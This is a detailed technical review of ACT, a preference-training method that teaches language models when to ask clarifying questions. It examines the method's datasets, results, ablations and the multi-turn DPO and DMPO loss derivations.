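Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a request to a database. The user writes "Show me information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft", but wants only the average total number of passengers. The recorded assistant asked what specific information the user wanted. Gemini's loser is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. What happens next depends on the model's own response:

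| The model's response | What follows | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a query at once | Nothing, because the action is wrong | The recorded question | The model's query |
| Asks "Are you looking for…" | The user explains, and the model's query computes a maximum | The recorded question | The model's question, the user's reply and the wrong query |
| Asks "Are you looking for…" | The user explains, and the model's query computes an average | The model's question, the user's reply and the right query | Gemini's query |

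When the model answers an ambiguous request with a query instead of a question, ACT rejects the query without running it, so a correct guess loses just as a wrong one does. In this example, Gemini's losing query might even have been correct, since it and the query the user wants both begin with "SELECT avg". On clear requests, a needless question loses even if it would have led to the right answer. ACT therefore penalises asking too much, which double-turn preferences do only in their tie-break.

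In the middle row, both the winner and the loser start with a question. Although the method's name suggests that it always contrasts actions, two of the six possible cases don't:

| Recorded action | The model's response | Resulting pair | Do the first responses take different actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Answers | Recorded question beats the model's answer | Yes |
| Ask | Asks, then fails | Recorded question beats the model's trajectory | No |
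| Ask | Asks, then succeeds | The model's trajectory beats Gemini's answer | Yes |
| Answer | Asks | Recorded answer beats the model's question | Yes |
| Answer | Answers wrongly | Recorded answer beats the model's answer | No |
| Answer | Answers correctly | The model's answer beats Gemini's question | Yes |

The fifth case is probably common, because most recorded turns are answers and the models in these experiments often answered wrongly. ACT therefore also trains on many pairs that contrast a right answer with a wrong one, like those in an ordinary quality dataset. This makes the method more sensible than its name suggests, but it also makes it harder to attribute the results to the contrast between actions.

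In the second case, if the model asks a good question, gets a useful reply and then writes a bad query, the update lowers the probability of the whole trajectory, including the question. The loss has further problems because the trajectory contains the simulated user's words and is much longer than the single question preferred over it.

Chen and colleagues confirm in a post on Google's research blog that the update uses the DPO objective. They call the method "quasi-online" because it samples one response from the model and takes the other from elsewhere. Sampling both from the model would not guarantee two different actions. Instructing the model to ask in one case and answer in the other could force the difference, but the two responses would then have different prompts, and the normalising term in DPO cancels only when the prompt is shared.

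On the financial dataset, the best results came with β at 0.01, a tenth of Rafailov and colleagues' default. With β this low, the gradient hardly weakens as the model moves away from the reference model. If the guess starts with a log-probability 8 higher than the question's, the gradient's weight is still 0.48 when the two become equally likely, so training can easily overcome an initial lean towards guessing. However, such a low β does almost nothing to keep the model near the reference model, although the low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, limits how far it moves in practice.

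### Three sets of ambiguous requests

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on financial questions, questions about short passages, and database requests. People wrote the ambiguous requests in the first two datasets, in very different ways, and a language model wrote those in the third.

The financial questions and the receivables example come from *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022). *PACIFIC* builds on an existing set of questions about tables and text in financial reports, with answers by experts. Pairs of postgraduate students in finance and similar subjects turned these into conversations. One student rewrote the questions to follow on from each other, and made some of them ambiguous by leaving out one detail. The other student, as the assistant, asked for the missing detail, and the user's next turn supplied it.

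The original question asked for the average recorded investment of lease and loan receivables for the Americas in December 2019. The student removed "lease and loan receivables". When the assistant asked which kind of recorded investment the user meant, the user said both lease and loan receivables, so the right answer was 5,072.5 million. The guess of 3,419 and the two-figure answer would both have been wrong for this user.

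PACIFIC has 2,757 conversations and 19,008 assistant turns, of which 13% are clarifying questions. Since each ambiguous request lacks exactly one detail, the recorded questions tend to follow a pattern, such as "Which region are you asking about?" They identify what is missing but usually don't list the options, so they fall somewhere between the good and poor questions about the receivables.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built *Abg-CoQA* from existing conversations about passages from stories, news and encyclopaedia articles. They cut off all but the last one or two exchanges and selected questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but wrongly with the shortened one. Crowd workers marked 994 of 8,615 questions as ambiguous. For each of these, they wrote a clarifying question, the possible replies and the answer that each reply would lead to. In one example, the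 conversation is about Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa*, and the user asks "What did she do?" The assistant has to find out whether "she" is the actress or her character.

This ambiguity is more natural and varied than in PACIFIC. In a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, about half left unclear what a word such as "she" referred to, and about a quarter left unclear which time the user meant. The workers' clarifying questions were also more specific. Nearly half proposed one reading for the user to confirm, and most of the others offered a choice.

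Chen and colleagues made the third dataset, AmbigSQL, themselves. They used Gemini Ultra to rewrite clear database requests so that they left out what information the user wanted, who or what it was about, or how to present it. For example, "How many singers do we have?" became "Tell me about the singers." Gemini also wrote a clarifying question for each ambiguous request. The training set has 7,000 clear requests and 7,000 ambiguous ones.

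When Gemini Ultra wrote queries for the ambiguous versions of these requests, 31.2% returned the right result, compared with 77.0% after a clarifying question and a reply. The user's reply was the original clear request, so the comparison mostly shows that clear requests are easier than vague ones.

The simulated user for AmbigSQL is also given the target query and instructed to rephrase the request to match it. "Could you give me more details?" would probably get the same full reply as a much better question. The outcome test can therefore teach the model to write better queries after clarification, but it does little to separate good questions from poor ones. For PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, the simulated user works from a summary of what the user wants to know, so its replies can depend more on the question it was asked.

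### Results with few conversations

All the main experiments used Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model already trained with DPO on general preferences, and trained it further on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. Fifty typical PACIFIC conversations contain about 340 assistant turns, of which only about 40 are clarifying questions.

Chen and colleagues use macro F1 to score the choice between asking and answering. The F1 for asking combines the share of the model's questions that were needed with the share of ambiguous requests on which it asked. The F1 for answering is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two. A model that never asked would take the right action on 84% of the PACIFIC test turns, but its macro F1 would be only 46.

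Two other scores measure the answers. Final-answer F1 compares the words and numbers in the model's answer after any simulated replies with those in the reference answer. Post-clarification F1 makes the same comparison only for conversations in which the model asked a clarifying question.

One of the baselines, iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO), is also a form of DPO that trains on the model's own samples. It teaches the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and was designed for tasks such as arithmetic.

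| PACIFIC conversations | Method | Macro F1 | Final-answer F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| 50 | IRPO | 67.7 | 56.7 | 34.4 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 100 | SFT | 82.3 | 60.3 | 49.9 |
| 100 | IRPO | 84.5 | 55.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | ACT | 86.0 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| 250 | SFT | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| 250 | IRPO | 85.4 | 58.4 | 40.3 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

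With 50 training conversations, ACT scores 13.2 points higher than SFT on choosing the action. The lead falls to 3.7 points with 100 conversations and 2.7 with 250. SFT with 100 conversations matches ACT with 50, so using ACT improved action choice about as much as collecting another 50 conversations. It helped more with answering after clarification, where ACT with 50 conversations slightly beats SFT with 250.

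At 50 conversations, the lead is 13.2 points in choosing actions but only 0.6 in final-answer F1. Ambiguous requests make up just 16% of the test, and the model often gets the answer wrong whichever action it takes first.

The scores for answers may also make ACT look better than it is because ACT, unlike the SFT models, was trained with the same simulated user that appears in the test. Zhang, Knox and Choi used a different simulator for testing to avoid this problem. Macro F1 on the first response does not depend on the simulated user, so it is the safer comparison.

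In one of the paper's examples, a table lists a company's total liabilities as $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018, and the user asks for the total liabilities without naming a year. After SFT on 50 conversations, the model answered $909. After ACT, it asked which year, and gave the right figure once the simulated user replied "2018".

On the other two datasets, SFT and IRPO sometimes chose actions better than ACT did. Chen and colleagues did not run IRPO on Abg-CoQA.

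| Conversations | Method | Abg-CoQA macro F1 | Abg-CoQA similarity to the right final answer | AmbigSQL macro F1 | AmbigSQL final queries correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SFT | 44.6 | 64.2 | 77.4 | 21.9% |
| 50 | IRPO | – | – | 91.0 | 27.8% |
| 50 | ACT | 52.3 | 68.8 | 80.7 | 43.6% |
| 100 | SFT | 52.6 | 69.4 | 97.2 | 43.3% |
| 100 | IRPO | – | – | 96.1 | 45.0% |
| 100 | ACT | 51.1 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 48.0% |
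| 250 | SFT | 53.5 | 66.2 | 99.7 | 51.0% |
| 250 | IRPO | – | – | 97.1 | 49.7% |
| 250 | ACT | 53.3 | 75.1 | 99.8 | 52.3% |

On Abg-CoQA, ACT's advantage is in the final answers, while SFT is slightly ahead at choosing the action with both 100 and 250 conversations. In the first version of the paper, by Chen and colleagues, SFT on 250 conversations scored only 45.1 at choosing the action, and ACT scored 53.3. In the final version, SFT scores 53.5 and ACT's score is unchanged, so a better SFT run was enough to reverse the order. None of these scores is good, since a model that never asked would get about 47.

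When trained on 50 AmbigSQL conversations, IRPO was far better than ACT at choosing the action but wrote far fewer correct queries. With 100 or more conversations, models trained with any of the three methods almost always asked for clarification when they should have. That suggests the rewritten requests are easy to recognise, perhaps because one model produced all of them using the same few recipes. The amount of training data also mattered more than the method, as SFT on all 14,000 training examples got 63.1% of the final queries right, compared with 52.3% for ACT on 250.

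Much larger models of the time were competitive without fine-tuning. With ten PACIFIC conversations in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 81.4, about the same as ACT trained on 50 conversations. On AmbigSQL, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 66.5% of the final queries right, more than any version of Zephyr.

### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out where the gains came from. They used 50 PACIFIC conversations each time, the setting where ACT has its largest lead over SFT.

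| Training on 50 PACIFIC conversations | Macro F1 | Final-answer F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| DPO on the fixed action pairs, no sampling | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| Sampling, but no simulated conversation | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs improves the choice of action by 5.8 points over SFT but lowers both answer scores. Sampling from the model adds 6.6 points to the choice of action. Simulating the rest of the conversation adds less than a point to the choice of action and 7.1 points to post-clarification F1. So on this dataset, the model learned when to ask mostly from the pairs and the sampling, while the simulation mainly helped it use the reply.

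In ACT, the simulation starts only after the model has taken the recorded action, so its outcome cannot change which action is preferred. It can only count for or against how the model carries out that action.

The test with random actions seems at first to settle whether action contrast matters. Chen and colleagues drew both the winning and the losing action at random, and macro F1 fell to 63.2, below SFT. They take this as evidence that the contrast is necessary. But random actions do more than remove the contrast. If the two draws are independent, each of these four kinds of pair makes up a quarter of the data:

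- the right action beats the wrong one, as in normal ACT
- the wrong action beats the right one
- both responses take the right action
- both responses take the wrong action

Half of the winners therefore take the wrong action, and a quarter of the pairs directly reward it. A model trained on so many wrong labels should do badly whether or not contrast between actions is useful. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of contrast, which they could have done by keeping every winner and replacing only the losers with poor responses that take the same action as the winner.

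The test without sampling is cleaner because the prompts and the original pairs stay the same. Chen and colleagues think the fixed losers may be too different from anything the model would write, or too easy to tell from the winners. Both explanations are plausible, and the style shortcut would have a similar effect. Besides changing the source of the responses, sampling lets the classifier correct the model's own mistakes and can add pairs where both responses take the same action. Some of the 6.6 points may come from these other changes.

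ACT also improved models that lacked Zephyr's earlier preference training. Macro F1 rose from 57.7 to 75.7 for Mistral 7B, Zephyr's base model, and from 57.7 to 62.7 for Gemma 2B. Gemma's post-clarification F1 reached only 24.8, so a very small model may learn to ask clarifying questions without being able to make much use of the answers.

### Quality pairs against action pairs

It is more useful to compare against the way developers usually build pairs without annotators than against random actions. They take the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, and let both models either ask or answer. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues called this "naive DPO" and used Gemini Ultra 1.0 as the stronger model and the smaller Gemini Pro 1.0 as the weaker one. In the final version, they replaced this baseline with two others of the same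 kind, reported in an appendix.

| Training pairs | The winner's source, macro F1 when prompted | 50 conversations | 100 conversations | 250 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 over Gemini Pro 1.0 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro over Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.4 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 71.9 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Fixed action pairs, no sampling | – | 74.8 | – | – |
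| Full ACT | – | 82.2 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

Naive DPO's score of 59.4 may reflect its teacher, Gemini Ultra, rather than the lack of action pairs. Gemini Ultra's own macro F1, in the second column, is 49.4, close to that of a model that never asks. Nearly all the winners must have been answers, even for ambiguous requests, so the pairs did little to train the model to ask. The comparison shows the harm of learning from a teacher that guesses, but it provides little evidence about quality pairs from a teacher that asks at the right times.

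The later baselines used teachers that were better at this, and with 50 conversations the advantage of action pairs disappears. DPO scored 74.8 with the fixed action pairs, and 75.5 and 74.8 with the two sets of quality pairs. Full ACT does much better than all three, but it also samples from the model and checks the outcomes, which was not done with the quality pairs. A fairer test would add the same sampling to the quality pairs.

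The fixed action pairs did give better answers. Their post-clarification F1 was 40.5, compared with 30.8 and 31.9 for the quality pairs, and their final-answer F1 was about three points higher. Action contrast may explain little of this improvement, since the winners in the action pairs are correct turns from the dataset, while the winners in the quality pairs are whatever Gemini or Claude wrote.

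The quality pairs do contain some action contrast, though not by design. Claude 3 Haiku's macro F1 of 46.9 suggests that it hardly ever asked a question, so when Sonnet asked one, the losing response was almost always an answer. Nearly all the quality pairs that contrast actions therefore favour asking.

On AmbigSQL, training on quality pairs sometimes worked better than ACT. With 50 conversations, the model trained on Claude's pairs got 41.2% of its queries right after asking a question, compared with 38.1% for ACT, although ACT got more right across all requests. With 100 conversations, the model trained on Claude's pairs chose the right action 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% for ACT.

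Some of these results are odd. The model trained on Gemini 1.5 pairs got worse at choosing actions as its training data grew, and naive DPO rose from 61.3 to 87.7 although the preferred responses in its training pairs rarely contained questions. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to know how much they would vary between runs, and differences of one or two points should not count for much.

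The case for ACT as a whole is therefore stronger than the case for action contrast alone. The full method beat every other form of training on PACIFIC at every size, but the closest comparison between fixed action pairs and quality pairs showed no difference in how well the model learned when to ask.

### Conversations without action labels

Most conversation logs have no annotation of which turns ask and which answer. Chen and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the recorded PACIFIC turns without any examples. It agreed with the dataset's labels 98.5% of the time, and training on its labels cost very little:

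| Source of the action labels | Macro F1, 50 conversations | 100 conversations | 250 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 82.2 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.1 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

They see this as promising for conversations "in the wild", but Gemini only had to recognise whether a turn was a question. Judging whether the assistant should have asked one is much harder, and the students who wrote PACIFIC had already made that judgement.

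In ordinary chat logs, the assistant often guesses what the user means. ACT would then treat the guess as the winner and have a language model write a clarifying question as the loser, which would train the model to guess more. Chen and colleagues recognise that some data needs filtering first, and suggest using the user's later messages to infer whether they were satisfied, as in *WildFeedback*. That would remove some bad winners but would not supply the good questions that the assistant never asked.

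### Noisy labels and hand-built tests

ACT relies on the recorded action even when people disagree about it. To measure agreement on Abg-CoQA, Guo and colleagues had two crowd workers judge the same 68 questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26.

This affects how to read the macro F1 scores on Abg-CoQA. Suppose two people each call a share p of the questions ambiguous, and their kappa is κ. Scoring one against the other gives an F1 of p + κ(1 − p) for asking and (1 − p) + κp for answering. The average is (1 + κ)/2, which is 63 here on a scale of 100. Never asking scores about 47, so the useful range is about 16 points wide. ACT and SFT both score around 53 with 250 conversations. SFT's lead of 0.2 there is no evidence that it is better, and its lead of 1.5 with 100 conversations is very weak evidence. The estimate of 63 is also rough, because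 it comes from just 68 questions.

For PACIFIC, Chen and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.62 as a reason to trust the labels. Deng and colleagues obtained that figure from two people who checked the finished conversations for mistakes, so it doesn't measure agreement about ambiguity. The labels may well be reliable anyway, since the students deliberately made questions ambiguous by removing a detail. But some of the shortened questions might still have an obvious meaning, and nobody measured how often two readers would agree that a clarifying question was needed.

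The tests of success are another weak point, because developers have to build one for each task. In one PACIFIC example, a user asks for a company's net profit or loss after tax. The model trained with ACT asks which year, and after the reply it answers "$(9,819)", from a table that evidently gives the figure in thousands. The reference answer is $9.8 million, which is how the accompanying text states the same loss, and the paper counts the model's answer as wrong. If this happened in training, a trajectory with a good question and the right amount could be treated as the losing one.

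For SQL, the test is more objective because it compares the results of running the two queries. Open-ended requests, such as help with an essay, have no reference answer to compare with, so ACT would need a language model to judge the outcome and would inherit that model's biases.

A single right answer also limits how much the model can explore. Chen and colleagues point out that when the target is a short calculation, a successful trajectory may be almost identical to the recorded one. In that case, using it to replace the winner barely changes the pair.

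The experiments are deliberately small. Chen and colleagues argue that ACT is most useful when conversations are scarce, for example because they are private or the product is new, and they expect SFT to catch up as data grows. Their conference slides list training on large amounts of unlabelled data as future work. ACT is also much more expensive per conversation than SFT. Training on 250 PACIFIC conversations took about 16 hours on eight A100 processors, with Gemini classifying responses and simulating the user. A developer who could spend that money on annotating a few hundred more conversations might do just as well.

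### Later work on the same datasets

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, later trained two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on PACIFIC using only SFT. Before training, both models answered almost every ambiguous request. Afterwards they asked for clarification on 68% and 71% of them, and took the right action on clear requests only one or two percentage points less often.

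The models learned to choose the right action well before they learned to carry it out. When they did ask about an ambiguous request, Llama reached the right final answer only 28% of the time and Qwen only 18%. The test was strict, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" unless the model's question had the same meaning as the recorded one, so the failures include both bad questions and bad answers.

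Su and Healey did not test ACT, but their results affect which of its gains look most valuable. If SFT can teach a model when to ask, given enough conversations, then ACT's 13-point lead in macro F1 matters mainly to developers with very little data. The gains after clarification could be useful more widely. In the ablations, these gains came mostly from simulating the conversation, which doesn't require pairs that contrast actions.

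In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) compared ACT with their own reinforcement learning method, CIGAsk. They note that ACT's training code is not fully available, so their main results use its published scores. On PACIFIC, they list an F1 of 0.681 for ACT and 0.795 for CIGAsk.

That gap is hard to interpret. CIGAsk used a newer model, Qwen2.5 7B, and could use the full training set of 15,087 turns, while ACT's score comes from 250 conversations. The two figures also measure different things. ACT's 0.681 compares its immediate response with the recorded turn, so a clarifying question gets credit for sharing words with the recorded question. CIGAsk's 0.795 is for final answers, and the matching figure for ACT is 0.657. Li and colleagues reasonably present the external scores as points of reference, not as a direct contest. Their description of ACT as an offline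 method that cannot adapt to the model's changing behaviour fits only the fixed pairs it starts from. Full ACT samples from the current model throughout training, and on PACIFIC this sampling accounts for about half of its lead over SFT in choosing the action.

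## Loss functions for conversations of unequal length

When ACT simulates a conversation, one side of the resulting pair can contain a question, a user's reply and a final answer, while the other is a single direct answer. The two sides then differ in length and share a prompt only for the model's first response, so DPO has to be derived again for whole conversations.

### What remains of the normalising term

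Number the model's responses from 0, and write s_t for the conversation before response y_t. For the receivables, s₀ is the table and the user's request. If the model asks, s₁ adds its question and the user's reply. Let V(s) be the reward that the best policy would still collect from s on average, less the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy π_opt then satisfies

r(s_t, y_t) = β log[ π_opt(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] + V(s_t) − E[V(s_{t+1})]

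where E averages over the replies the user might give to y_t, and V is zero once the conversation has ended. V(s) takes the place of β log Z(s) in the single-turn derivation. Adding this up over a conversation with T responses gives

total reward = β Σ_t log[ π_opt(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] + V(s₀) + Σ_{t≥1} ( V(s_t) − E[V(s_t)] )

Both conversations start from s₀, so V(s₀) cancels, but the last sum does not. That sum is empty for a direct answer and has one term for a conversation with one clarifying question. The term measures how much easier or harder the user's reply made the task than expected.

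Suppose 60% of users mean leases and the rest mean loans. After asking which they mean, the model answers all of the lease users correctly and 75% of the loan users, so its average success rate is 0.9. Ignoring the penalty, a reply of "leases" leaves a term of +0.10 and a reply of "loans" leaves −0.15. With β at 0.1, the −0.15 term is as large as a change of 1.5 in a response's log-probability. A loss that ignores these terms attributes the effect of the user's intent to the model's behaviour. The errors average out only if replies appear in the training data in the same proportions as in real use. ACT accepts a simulated trajectory as the winner only when it succeeds, so its winners probably contain too many replies that make success easy.

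Applying the single-turn formula at every turn leaves a separate normalising term, β log Z(s_t), for each state. Most of these terms cancel once V includes the value of later turns, and what remains depends on chance in the user's replies, not on length. If a tool always returns the same output for the same call, nothing remains, and adding up the log-ratios is correct even when one conversation is five times as long as the other. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a more serious failure, concluding that the terms cannot cancel over several turns. *CHiP* (2025), a method for models that handle images as well as text, makes the same point about individual tokens, because the normalising terms differ once the two responses have different beginnings.

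*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), by Xiong and colleagues, uses this kind of summed loss for agents that solve maths problems with tools. The same difference between the value of the next state and its expected value appears in the paper's theoretical analysis. The difference matters little when the agent calls a calculator, but it matters more when the agent asks a clarifying question, because people who type the same request can give quite different answers.

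### Words the model did not choose

A trajectory with a clarifying question also contains text that the user wrote. Its probability is

π(y₀ | s₀) × P(u | s₀, y₀) × π(y₁ | s₁)

where u is the user's reply and P describes how users behave. P is the same whichever model asked the question, so it cancels when one divides the probability under the trained model by that under the reference model. The correct loss therefore contains only the model's own responses.

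Software that treats the entire trajectory as one long response replaces P(u | s₀, y₀) with the model's own probability of writing the user's words, which training can change. Suppose the question and the final answer have each gained 1 in log-probability and the guess has lost 1. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the gradient weight is 0.43. If the model has also learned to predict the simulated user's phrasing, and the user's reply has gained 20, the margin becomes 2.3 and the weight falls to 0.09. Updates to the model's own words then shrink to about a fifth of their proper size. In a losing trajectory, the same mistake trains the model to assign a lower probability to an ordinary user reply.

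Developers avoid this by masking certain tokens, which leaves them out of the loss but keeps them in the context for later responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says the loss for tool-using agents should include the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, but not tool results or retrieved passages. It warns that a masking mistake can silently ruin a fine-tuning run. The rule covers only tools, but the reason for it applies equally to a user's reply, which the model also did not write.

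Chen and colleagues do not mention such a mask for ACT. They apply the DPO loss to "responses or trajectories", and the trajectories in the final version of their paper include the user's words. The first version is inconsistent about failures. In its text, the loser is only the model's first response, but in its pseudocode, the loser is the whole trajectory. The training code might settle this, but it is not fully available.

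If ACT trains on the user's words, this probably does little damage to the gradient weight on PACIFIC, where β was 0.01, because a gain of 20 on the reply would add only 0.2 to the margin. But the user's tokens would still receive updates as strong as the model's own, so the model would partly be trained to imitate Gemini's simulated user.

### Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization

Shi and colleagues' Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO) changes the penalty so that the normalising term is the same in every state. Ordinary RLHF penalises the model for choosing different responses from the reference model in a given state, whereas DMPO penalises it for visiting different combinations of state and response. The paper calls these combinations state-action pairs, where an action is an entire response.

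The frequency of visits under a policy π is

d_π(s, y) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) × Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t P(s_t = s, y_t = y | π)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less, and the fraction in front makes the frequencies add up to 1. DMPO then looks for the policy that maximises

Σ_{s,y} d_π(s, y) r(s, y) − β KL( d_π ‖ d_ref )

This has the same form as the single-turn problem, so it has the same kind of solution:

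d_opt(s, y) = d_ref(s, y) exp( r(s, y)/β ) / Z

r(s, y) = β log[ d_opt(s, y) / d_ref(s, y) ] + β log Z

Z now sums over all states as well as all responses, so it is a single constant.

The β log Z term does not cancel between conversations of different lengths. The discounted reward of a trajectory contains this term once for each response, multiplied by γ^t. With γ at 0.9, a direct answer contains it once, and a clarifying question followed by an answer contains it 1.9 times. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply each trajectory's total by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T), which leaves exactly one β log Z on each side, so the terms cancel.

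The remaining step is to replace the visiting frequencies with something a program can calculate. A state contains the full conversation so far, so there is only one way to reach it. The chance of reaching s_t and giving response y_t is the product of the model's probabilities for every response up to and including y_t, times the probabilities of the user's replies. (The formula in the paper leaves out y_t itself, which must be a slip, because the stated weights follow only if it is included.) The users' probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the loss masks their words automatically:

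log[ d_θ(s_t, y_t) / d_ref(s_t, y_t) ] = Σ_{k=0}^{t} log[ π_θ(y_k | s_k) / π_ref(y_k | s_k) ]

An early response appears in the sum for its own turn and again for every later turn, while the last response appears only once. Collecting the terms for response t gives its weight:

φ(t, T) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) × Σ_{j=t}^{T−1} γ^j = γ^t (1 − γ^{T−t}) / (1 − γ^T)

The loss for a winning trajectory with T_w responses and a losing one with T_l is then

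L = −log σ( β Σ_t φ(t, T_w) log[ π_θ(y_t^w | s_t^w) / π_ref(y_t^w | s_t^w) ] − β Σ_t φ(t, T_l) log[ π_θ(y_t^l | s_t^l) / π_ref(y_t^l | s_t^l) ] )

### The weights for a clarifying question

The direct answer has T = 1 and a weight of 1. The clarification has T = 2. With γ at 0.9, its question has a weight of 1 and the answer after the user's reply has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47. The table compares this weighting with other weightings of the same pair.

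| Weighting | Clarifying question | Answer after the reply | Direct answer | Total for the clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.47 |
| DMPO, γ close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO always gives the first response a weight of 1, so the question and the guess are weighted equally. The weight of the answer after the user's reply approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. In a conversation with T responses, the weight of the last one approaches 1/T. This suits a developer who mainly wants to teach the model when to ask. It fits ACT's results less well, because simulating the conversation mostly improved ACT's answers after clarification, and DMPO with γ near 1 would train those answers about half as strongly as the first response.

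As γ approaches 0, only the first responses contribute to the loss. DMPO then compares the question with the guess and uses the later conversation only to set the preference label, much as in Zhang, Knox and Choi's double-turn preferences.

The length-normalised loss also assumes that people label conversations by comparing their weighted average reward per response, instead of their total discounted reward. If a right final answer is worth 1 and a question is worth nothing, a right guess scores 1 and a right answer after a question scores 0.47. By that standard, a guess that succeeds 60% of the time is better than a question that leads to the right answer 90% of the time, by 0.60 to 0.43. The model won't necessarily learn to guess, because DMPO is trained only on the preference labels, not on these rewards. But a developer who labels by final success is using a different standard from the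 one in the derivation.

The normalisation also counts responses rather than tokens, so a 200-token final answer still contributes far more terms to the loss than a ten-token question, even at a weight of 0.47.

### Why the loss is only an approximation

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that visits states at the frequencies in their solution. A model can answer after a clarification only as often as it asks for one. Suppose β is 1, a right final answer earns 1, and a question earns 0. The formula then multiplies the reference model's ratio of right answers to questions by e, about 2.7. If the reference model answers correctly after 90% of its questions, the solution would require more than two right answers for every question, which is impossible.

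They go further and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing environments with several turns, and that DMPO is a good approximation. They add that DMPO is exact in many cases, but do not give the conditions. The exact cancellation that first motivated the method therefore holds for an ideal solution that a real policy may be unable to reach. Only experiments can show whether DMPO is better than summed DPO.

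### Tests on shopping, science and household tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three simulated environments. In WebShop an agent buys a product that matches a description, in ScienceWorld it carries out elementary science experiments through text commands, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks, also in text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on expert trajectories, then used those trajectories as the winners and ones generated by the fine-tuned models as the losers. In the "noisy" setting, the losers included trajectories full of repeated steps or meaningless words.

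The figures below are average rewards in the noisy setting, on a scale of 0 to 1. "New" tasks are of kinds that do not appear in the training data.

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama 2, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
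| Mistral, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.006, and several differences were no larger than the variation between the three random seeds. DMPO also had an extra setting to tune, γ, with ten values between 0.1 and 0.99.

In the "clean" setting, they removed the noisy losers and compared DMPO with other methods, using Llama 2.

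| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert trajectories | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO, repeated exploration with ordinary DPO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

DMPO clearly outperforms ETO on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, but its lead elsewhere is negligible. Removing the noisy rejected examples had a larger effect than changing the loss, raising DMPO's score by 0.035 on WebShop, 0.105 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 0.033 on new ones.

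Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to the normalising term. I doubt much of that term remains in a shop simulator or a text game, because these programs mostly respond to the same command in the same way. Two of their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that DMPO helps by giving less weight to the junk at the end of a long failed attempt. When they grouped the noisy losing attempts by length, DPO's performance on ScienceWorld fell quickly as the attempts got longer, while DMPO's held up. On WebShop, a small γ worked best with noisy losing attempts and a larger one with clean ones. A clarifying conversation of two or three turns has much less room for junk, so the benefit there could be smaller.

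### Pairing whole trajectories or matched segments

ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation) changes the training data but not the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, the agent explores the environment to improve its set of preference pairs, trains on them with DPO, and repeats the process. This resembles how ACT replaces losing responses during training, but ETO doesn't check whether the model asked or answered. Exploring is easy when the environment is a program, but for clarifying questions each attempt needs a user or a user simulator.

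Comparing only trajectories with the same number of turns also avoids the length problem. Shi and colleagues point out that contrastive preference learning, Hejna and Rafailov's regret-based method, has this restriction. Segment-level DPO (SDPO), a method for social dialogue, compares segments of equal length from a better and a worse conversation, so the constant terms in DMPO's derivation cancel without length normalisation.

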